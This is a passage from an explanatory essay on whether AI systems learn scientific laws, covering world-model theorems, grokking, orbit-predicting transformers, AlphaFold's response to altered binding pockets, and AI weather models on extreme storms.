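which means q = 0.375. The best agent switches its bet at that point. If the headache model is true, it should bet on a headache as soon as q is above zero. So anyone who sees where a successful agent switches can calculate what the pill does, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a causal model.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent stays reliable under changes to every variable in the environment, and that its decisions don't affect the outcome they are about. They expect that they could drop the second assumption. More importantly, they don't claim that anyone can train such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and won't be robust. An agent that knew only the survey couldn't tell where to switch its bet.

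Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result for agents that change their surroundings over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see completely, and it can get from any state to any other. The rules of the environment never change. A goal may require up to n subgoals in order. If the agent achieves every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, then its choices determine the true probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

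√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51 subgoals, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent's model could give the event a probability of zero. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. When Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

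This is a good formal reason to think that competence at many long tasks requires more than a few heuristics. But a *world model* here is only a table of what each action does in each state. For the artificial environment, it would have 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and an agent could store them one by one. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know a few principles from which the 2,000 numbers follow. The agent is also general only in the sense that it can pursue many goals in one unchanging world, which is very different from using a law of orbits to predict how a stone falls. Richens and colleagues say they can't make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

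### A discovery without an error to correct

Even a system that can experiment needs ideas to test. *Abduction* means proposing a new hypothesis because it would explain something otherwise puzzling. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that large language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that scientific invention requires. His main evidence is Einstein's discovery of general relativity, the theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

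Zahavy argues against an idea he attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of compression. On this view, a scientist looks for a short program that reproduces the observations, and the pleasure of discovery comes from how quickly the observations become simpler to describe. Zahavy replies that when Einstein started in 1907, Newton's theory was so accurate that there was hardly anything to correct. Its only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a hidden planet called Vulcan. The drift is 43 arcseconds a century, so it would take about eleven centuries to add up to the eight arcminutes that made Kepler give up on a circular orbit. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to drive a change in the theory.

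Einstein couldn't have deduced his principles either, because deduction has to start from principles. Zahavy concludes that Einstein got them by imagining physical experiences. In one, a man falling from a roof feels no gravity, and in another, a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space sees loose objects "fall" to the floor exactly as they would on Earth.

Prediction error didn't start Einstein's search, but Zahavy's own history shows that it later helped him choose which equations to settle on. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that his draft theory predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly, and on 18 November he announced that his revised equations predicted it correctly.

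Reducing errors is only one way to improve compression. It shortens only the second term in the sum L(H) + L(D | H), and a better theory can also shorten the first. Newtonian physics has two kinds of mass. *Inertial mass* measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and *gravitational mass* measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory has to include this agreement as a separate fact, whereas Einstein made it a principle from which other results follow.

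Zahavy answers that such simplicity is often visible only afterwards. Einstein worked through complicated equations that turned out to be wrong, and a system that favored short descriptions might have added the planet Vulcan instead. He is probably right if the system considers only the observations of 1907. Adding a hidden planet takes a handful of numbers, far less than the whole branch of geometry needed to describe curved spacetime. But physicists also had to reconcile Newton's theory with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Any attempt to combine the two in one short description would have run into the conflict between them, however accurate each was in its own field.

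A search that accepts only immediate improvements would still get stuck on the way, but not all searches work like that. Djajadikerta mentions a famous move by AlphaZero that looked poor by ordinary chess standards but proved useful much later. Unlike a chess program, though, someone looking for a theory doesn't get a clear result at the end of each attempt.

The case of Vulcan is also a problem for Zahavy's argument. Astronomers who proposed this unseen planet to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit were practising abduction, even though they were wrong. If a compression-driven system would have proposed Vulcan too, it can perform abduction but lacks the ability to pick a better hypothesis.

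### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Zahavy concedes that a model could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it might find a bug in a program. He also thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. And he accepts that the ARC puzzles already test whether a model can infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Models now do very well on the original puzzles, though they don't always use the intended rule.

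The remaining claim is that new physical principles have to come from simulated bodily experience. Zahavy supports it with Einstein's thought experiments and Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This is good evidence about how Einstein worked, but it doesn't show that such principles can't be found in other ways.

In fact, part of the route can be written in symbols. Let mᵢ be a body's inertial mass and m_g its gravitational mass. In a gravitational field of strength g, the body falls with acceleration

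a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g.

Since the two masses are equal, a = g for every body. In a box that accelerates upwards through empty space at g, every loose object also accelerates towards the floor at g, relative to the box. A system could derive from the equations that the motions are identical, without ever having felt anything. Einstein's boldest step was to suppose that no experiment, including one with light, could distinguish the box from a gravitational field. A beam of light that crosses the accelerating box follows a curved path relative to its walls, so gravity must bend light as well.

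No observation in 1907 forced him to suppose this. A language model could easily write down such a conjecture, but it could also write down thousands of others, and it would need a reason to pursue this one for years. Djajadikerta, like Shalyt and colleagues, worries that automated systems will favour ideas that agree with existing science. Simplicity isn't a reliable guide either. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but it was wrong. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of a hidden ether at first explained the known data about as well as Einstein's special relativity.

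This is a serious practical obstacle, but people face it as well. Physicists had no formula for scoring new principles, and some defended the ether for years. To show that machines are incapable by their structure, someone would have to identify something that people use to choose between ideas and that no such machine could have. Zahavy proposes bodily experience, but he doesn't show that it's necessary. As a remedy, he suggests letting AI systems act in realistic simulated worlds, such as those that Google DeepMind's Genie generates. Genie learns its worlds from data, so even if Zahavy is right about language models, he has not found a limit on machine learning.

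### Which learners face a limit?

Of these arguments, only the no-free-lunch theorem applies to all machine learning. It applies equally to people, so it gives no reason to expect that people will find theories and machines won't.

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a system can learn by passive observation. However accurate such a system becomes, its observations alone don't justify answers about interventions. It also needs assumptions, experiments, or reports of experiments, all of which machines can have. We should therefore be most suspicious of a system that learns only to continue recorded observations, like the planet program. Even such a system might arrive at the right law if it has a suitable inductive bias, so we can't tell from its predictions whether it has done so.

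## Do networks that predict well find the law behind the data?

If predictions alone can't show whether a network has found the right law, researchers can examine its internal computations, or train it on a new task and see how it answers cases the training data didn't cover. Both methods work best on small problems whose law is already known. The clearest success comes from modular arithmetic, which we use to tell the time.

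Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because on a clock face we add the numbers and drop the twelves. *Modular addition* does this with any number in place of 12, so on a clock with 7 hours, 5 + 4 = 2. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on such problems in *Grokking*. They found that a network could fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on problems it hadn't seen, and then, after much more training, get those right as well. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

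Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

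### Addition by rotation

The network had learned to add by turning. Here is the method on a clock with 7 hours, for 5 + 4.

1. Turn each number into a direction. One hour is 360 / 7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
2. Combine the two directions with the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the direction of 2 o'clock. The extra full turn has disappeared by itself.
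3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this direction. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less.
4. Do the same with clock hands that turn two or three times as fast, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hand | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Twice as fast | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
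| Three times as fast | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The extra hands matter more on a larger clock. With 113 hours and only the slow hand, the right answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998. The network used five hands, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the slow hand. If we give them equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

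This method can't easily be inferred from the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues looked for it inside the network. Only six of 56 possible speeds appeared to any real extent in the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs, and its later stages used only five of those. Just before the output, they found the cosine and sine of the sum at each of the five speeds, and the formulas in step 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in those numbers. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the error on unseen sums fell to about a fifth of its original level, so their formula added slightly better than the network did.

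When the researchers deleted the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but it improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of the frequencies instead. This addresses the concern that a network might contain the right representation without using it.

### Before the test score rises

Once the researchers knew the method, they could track it through training by measuring how well the network did with only the five speeds and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily for a long time before the test accuracy moved. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the rotation method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, so for thousands of passes the network contained a general rule that the usual test did not detect.

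The network lost the memorised answers because of *weight decay*, a setting that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step of training. Storing thousands of separate sums takes much more total weight than storing one rule that covers them all. This is the trade-off behind description length. In these experiments, networks trained without any pressure towards small weights did not go on to generalise.

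A late jump in test accuracy doesn't mean that a network has just discovered a law. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which only fits straight lines and planes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from problems like modular addition. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show which method a network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which networks learned a different method for modular addition, nicknamed "pizza", or several methods at once.

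Judged by the six criteria, the adding network does very well on economy but less well on scope, because every unseen sum uses the same 113 numbers as the training sums. It can't accept the number 114 as an input or switch to a 12-hour clock. People, rather than the network, stated the rule. The problem was also very favourable, with an exact law, no measurement errors and nearly a third of all possible cases in the training data.

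### A network that predicts orbits

In a harder test, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. This kind of transformer works on symbols from a fixed list, so they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network then predicted orbits in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect.

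That is roughly what Kepler could do. To test whether the network had also found Newton's law of gravitation, they devised an *inductive bias probe*. It uses an idea from the no-free-lunch theorem, that the way a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. A physicist who learns the force on a planet at a few points will use an inverse-square law to predict the rest. The probe checks whether a network does something similar.

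Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello, where the steps are easiest to follow.

1. Pick the world model to test for. In Othello it is the position on the board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position.
2. Label every position 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
3. Train a copy of the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the position it leads to.
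4. Have that copy label other sequences.
5. Start again with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

If the network represents games by their positions, two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same label every time, whatever the coins said. Two that lead to different positions should often get different labels. This gives two scores:

respects positions = P(same label, given the same position)

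distinguishes positions = 1 − P(same label, given different positions)

On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would respect positions perfectly but distinguish none. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting positions and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while an identical transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to base its labels on positions, although its top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

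For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were therefore weighted sums of these numbers, and the researchers tested whether orbits in similar states got similar answers. Compared with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state directly, the network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

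### Five laws of gravity

They also tested force directly. They trained the network to predict force, using the true values at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets. The force vectors it predicted for the remaining points were badly wrong.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a network can't infer that mass from the orbit, because it drops out, as we saw when deriving Kepler's third law from Newton's. The tests allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, the forces were scaled so that the largest on each orbit was 1. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the training data included two true force values from every test orbit. That is enough to fix the constant, so the network only has to find how the force changes with distance.

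The network still failed the larger test. Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on its predictions five times, each time on a different random sample, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where r is the distance and m₁ one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. The oracle, which only copied from the two most similar cases it had seen, did well enough for the same procedure to recover Newton's law all five times.

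Symbolic regression produced five different formulas from one network. If the network's predictions followed a short law, the samples should all have yielded it, as the oracle's did. Their disagreement is good evidence that there was no such law. It doesn't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. We can learn almost nothing about what the network was doing from the sines and cosines in these formulas.

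The researchers worried that the original simulations might have hidden the law, since a heavy star barely moves and they had left out the pull of planets on each other. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, in which the force correctly weakens with distance. But if distance is measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, moving a planet from 10 to 20 would weaken the force by a factor of about 22,000, when the true factor is 4.

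Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also took a small version of the test. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, but the instructions did not say that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly seen Newton's law in training, so they failed to recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

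### Enough of the board to play

Training rewarded the Othello networks for predicting the next move, and they learned as much of the board as that required. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained one to reconstruct the board. It often got the colour of some discs wrong, yet its board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In the probe, too, the transformer was worse at distinguishing positions that allowed the same moves (0.46) than positions that didn't (0.63).

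Other evidence from Othello is more favourable. Freeborn describes experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves. A small separate network could identify the colour of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity with an error rate of about 2%. When the experimenters altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even if no real game could lead to it. Like deleting the speeds in the adding network, this shows that the model was using the representation.

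The two sets of results are compatible. A network can use a representation of the board to predict moves and still not rely on it when learning something new from 100 examples. Learning to predict moves also helped with a new question. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to say whether black or white had more discs, one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. That passes the test for transfer described earlier. The probe is a stricter test, because the network must rely on the board over every other way of grouping games.

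### What people had built in

Other networks have recovered structure from solar system data, including one that led to Newton's law of gravity. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA's half-hourly positions for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. NASA calculates these positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than Newton's data. Because the data included moons, the mass of the central body varied, unlike in the data for the planet program in the first section.

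Their *graph network* treats each body as a point and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as a line between two points. For each pair, a neural network calculates an arrow F from the distance and direction between the bodies and from one adjustable number m for each body. The acceleration of body i is then

aᵢ = (sum of the arrows Fᵢⱼ from all other bodies j) / mᵢ, with Fⱼᵢ = −Fᵢⱼ.

Training adjusted both the neural network and the 31 numbers m until the accelerations matched. Symbolic regression on the arrows then gave Newton's formula for gravity. Using this formula, the researchers refitted m and got nearly the true masses of the planets and moons, relative to the Sun's. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

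This is a real success, but the equation above already contains Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass) and his third (every force has an equal and opposite partner). The researchers also ensured that the result would not depend on the solar system's position or orientation. The method still had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions. They argue that nobody can discover a theory without some, and they present their method as a tool for scientists rather than a replacement for them.

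*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) introduced SciNet, which had less physics built in. Like the later system of Li and colleagues, it reduced the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth to two numbers, each a combination of the planets' angles around the Sun. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) reports that SciNet's error was below 0.4%.

However, the designers had required that these numbers change at a constant rate. On the simple orbits in the simulation, the angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun meet that requirement, but the direction of Mars seen from the Earth doesn't, because Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards for weeks. The requirement therefore did much to steer SciNet towards Copernicus's Sun-centred description. It also explains why SciNet found combinations of the angles and not the angles themselves,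 since the combinations change at a constant rate too. The Earth moves about 0.99 degrees a day around the Sun and Mars about 0.52, so the sum of their angles grows by about 1.51 degrees a day and the difference by about 0.46. Li and colleagues dropped the requirement and their system still found constant rates, so the requirement mattered less than it seems to, at least when the simulated planets move uniformly.

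### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues published the most direct reply to Vafa and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, in February 2026. They wanted to know why the transformer had failed and how little they would have to change to make it succeed. They made three changes.

Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. To a transformer, each bin is a separate symbol, and at the start of training neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. To test how well the original network had learned this layout, they used a *linear probe*, which fits a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to a given quantity. The best match with the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit plotted in the network's internal coordinates appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Calculating an inverse-square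 force from such imprecise distances is difficult. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins made the error in the internal coordinates about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2, so twice as many bins would need more than twice as much data to keep the error the same.

The simplest fix is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the network's use of each prediction as the starting point for the next, which let small errors grow until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. They added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they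 tried.

With these two changes, the network learned to represent orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but they recovered the gravitational force with an R² of only about 0.9.

The change that gave them Newton was to let the network see only the last two positions. The force now matched with an R² of about 0.999, and the match with the ellipse fell to about 0.9. A small calculation shows why two positions make such a difference. In Newton's mechanics, if the steps in time are short,

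next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

For example, a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance produces an acceleration of 1, and each step lasts 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives (1.020, 0.199), where the planet would be if it moved in a straight line. Gravity pulls it towards the centre by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. A network given two positions gets the straight line by subtraction but still needs the acceleration. Two positions are also too few to trace the curve of the orbit.

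One could assume smooth space and tolerance of small errors for almost anything that moves. But assuming that two positions are enough amounts to assuming that forces determine accelerations, and Liu and colleagues chose the number because they knew that Newtonian mechanics has this form. Somebody who didn't know could have tried every memory length and compared the predictions, but that would have led them away from Newtonian mechanics, because the networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors than a force calculated from two.

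Another limit is that all the planets in these simulations orbit stars of the same mass. The "force" that the probes found is therefore a function of position alone, and the network could not have learned how force depends on the mass of the central body, which matters for Io because it orbits Jupiter. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes instead of repeating the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their network would use forces when learning something new. They point out that a probe finds force only if a person already knows to look for it.

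| Study | What people built in | What the network recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Very little physics | Accurate paths, no law of force |
| *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* | A few hidden numbers that change at constant rates | Combinations of angles around the Sun |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Smooth space, noise in training | The ellipse of each orbit |
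| Liu and colleagues, two positions | The same, and only the last two positions matter | The force at each point, for one mass of star |
| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's second and third laws, forces between pairs, no preferred place or direction | The law of gravity and the masses |

The systems recovered more of Newton's theory when people had built more of it into them. None started from general assumptions and arrived at the idea that forces cause accelerations. But the table doesn't show that a network couldn't, because the designs differ in many ways besides how much physics they contain, and the largest transformer here is tiny compared with current language models.

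### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn proposes that we should normally expect such mixed results. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that deep networks often learn real regularities but represent them as a patchwork of local rules, each reliable in its own area, instead of deriving them from a few principles.

He gives three reasons. A large network can fit its data in a great many ways, and most of them are patchworks of separate rules. Training makes small improvements, so it tends to reach a good enough patchwork before it reaches a single rule. Further training is then unlikely to replace the patchwork, because the error is already low and ordinary measures of error don't favor a single rule over a patchwork that fits equally well.

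He also cites evidence from arithmetic, where other language models have shown the same weakness with large numbers as GPT-3. Researchers who looked inside such models found what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a table of memorised sums or the general method. The orbit network fits his description too, since no single law explained its forces.

The adding network is the best evidence on the other side. Before it generalises, it memorises each sum separately, so getting one right is no reason to trust the next. Afterwards it uses a single rule to produce them all. Freeborn accepts this and concludes that networks can reach unity, provided that something in training favours simplicity, as weight decay does, and that there is a simple rule the network can represent. Alternatively, designers can build the structure in, as Lemos and colleagues did.

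Some apparent fragments may also result from what investigators look for. Researchers at first needed a complicated probe to read the board from Othello-GPT, because they were looking for black and white discs. A simple linear probe was enough when they looked for "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move. Freeborn treats this as a mild case of fracture, in which the network's variables differ from ours. But the network's variables suit the game better, because they let the same rule apply to both players, so the difference doesn't seem to count against the network's understanding.

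*From Kepler to Newton* raises the more serious difficulty that a network may organise what it learns around a few principles and still not learn the ones a physicist wants. Given 100 positions, the paper's network described each orbit almost perfectly with a few numbers, the ones Kepler would have used, rather than with a patchwork of rules. It didn't go further because its training task didn't require it to. If this is common, better training tasks would help more than pressure towards simplicity.

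Freeborn names no result that would refute his hypothesis. He claims only that fractured understanding is common, so one well-organised network can't refute it. The hypothesis would be in doubt if ordinary networks, with no physics built in, regularly turned out to contain a single rule once they had enough varied data. The Callisto check from the section on criteria would be a good way to test for this. Researchers could train an orbit network on systems with many different stars, then train it on one new fact that implies a heavier star, such as a shorter year for one planet. If the network has one law, its predictions for the other planets' years and for the force on each of them should all change by the right amounts. If it has fragments, its prediction for that planet's year will change and most of the others will stay the same.

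## Do AI systems for proteins and weather know the physics?

The orbit networks in the last section were small, and one short law governed everything they predicted. AlphaFold and GraphCast, both from Google DeepMind, are much larger. They deal with proteins and weather, where physicists know the basic laws but can't calculate the results by hand. Neither system was given those laws as equations, and Shalyt and colleagues treat both as part of a retreat from theory. The two systems could still have learned some of the physics from data, as the adding network learned a rule for addition.

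### What AlphaFold and GraphCast predict

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts the position of every atom. It also looks up related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two positions far apart in the chain keep changing together across this *alignment*, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes that biologists have measured. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is a *co-folding model*, which predicts a protein's shape together with the positions of other molecules attached to it.

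GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, each giving the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at points across the globe and at many heights. It predicts the snapshot six hours later and uses that prediction as input for the next step, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF made by correcting a physics-based model with observations.

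Both systems are very accurate. Given the site where a small molecule attaches to a protein, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position in over 93% of test cases. AutoDock Vina, a program that estimates the forces between atoms, did so in about 60%. But many proteins have close relatives in the archive, and the weather over any one region usually resembles earlier weather from the past forty years, so a system could do well by adapting the most similar example. To find out whether it does more than that, researchers have to change something that matters physically and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

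### Spoiling the pocket

A *ligand* is a small molecule that attaches to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Many drugs are ligands. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered such pockets so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was the ligand ATP in CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold it in place.

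Masters and colleagues made three sets of changes to the 11 amino acids closest to ATP. They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check their expectations, they also simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in the simulation | ATP in AlphaFold 3's prediction |
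|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | Within 0.2 ångströms of the true position |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | In the pocket, less precisely placed |
| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Still drawn to the pocket |
| Each replaced by one with very different properties | 0% | In the pocket |

The other three models gave similar results, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP also stayed in the emptied pocket 42% of the time in the simulation. The other two changes show much more clearly that the models failed to predict the effects of an intervention.

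Although a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere and can't output "it doesn't bind", it could have placed the ligand elsewhere on the surface and reported low confidence. When the researchers repeated the three changes on 285 protein–ligand pairs, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand where it was in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, largely regardless of its confidence.

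The models responded somewhat better to changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in the pocket. In their simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group but only 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved it out of the pocket gradually as methyl groups were added. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first. The researchers count this in Chai-1's favour, although by their own simulation it was too early. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 moved the molecule only partly, and only after the third replacement.

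Masters and colleagues conclude that the models place ligands according to patterns in the whole sequence rather than physical forces. They suggest that the predictions barely change because replacing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects the search for related proteins, so the models receive nearly the same alignment as before.

The models can do more than retrieve stored answers, at least for some natural proteins. Three of the four also correctly placed a ligand in MEK1, a protein–ligand pair that was absent from their training data and not very similar to anything in it. But when the researchers altered the binding pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind, the models left this ligand in place too.

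### Proteins that should fall apart

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) mutated whole proteins instead of pockets. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible, such as large water-loving amino acids in place of small water-avoiding ones. They compared the predicted shapes on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more means the same overall fold. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins on average. Its predictions changed just as little for 15 proteins known to switch between folds, even though the researchers targeted the regions responsible for the switch.

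They ran the same test on ESMFold, which reads only the protein's own sequence, not an alignment. Its predictions changed much sooner, mostly between 20% and 40%. This fits the alignment explanation, but the two systems also differ in other ways, and a prediction may change in the wrong way. ESMFold is also clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins.

Nobody made these damaged proteins in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) uses measured shape changes instead. It reports limited accuracy for AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, particularly for single mutations that strongly deform a protein.

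Feldman and colleagues mention another possible cause. The Protein Data Bank consists almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so AlphaFold has hardly any examples that show what stops a protein from folding, much as the planet program had no examples of a different central mass. If this is the main cause, training on damaged proteins would help.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

Withholding a whole kind of case from training tests a system's scope directly, but it requires training the system again from scratch. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an earlier relative of GraphCast that needs less computing power. They removed every global snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone.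 These snapshots made up a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on a set the same size as the reduced one, but with the strong storms included. They then tested all copies on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The copies trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The control copies did fairly well. The two groups were about equally good at predicting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong ones, so the usual scores would not have shown the difference.

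Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet can't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, but the way they removed the strong storms from the training data may have made this harder. They also had to delete the two snapshots before each one that crossed the 988 hPa limit. In the remaining data, no tropical storm close to the limit crossed it within the next 12 hours, so the data strongly supported a false rule that storms stop strengthening there.

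Their most encouraging result was that copies trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin. Without any strong storms from the Western Pacific, the network forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the fully trained version. It applied what it had learned from strong storms in other basins, even though its input indirectly reveals location and it could have learned that Pacific storms stay weak. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, though their pressure was just as low. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, rather than from condensing water vapour as tropical cyclones do.

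By the six criteria, success in a new basin is evidence of scope, because it involves the same question in a new place. It also suggests that the network distinguishes storms partly by how they work.

Sun and colleagues also checked one physical law directly. The height at which air pressure drops to a given value dips towards the centre of a cyclone. Above the layer of air near the ground, the steepness of this dip and the wind speed V at a distance r from the centre should approximately satisfy

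g × slope = V² / r + fV,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 20 degrees north and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a slope of 5.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 100 metres per second requires 20.9, nearly four times as much. A system that had learned this relation from weak storms could apply it to stronger ones.

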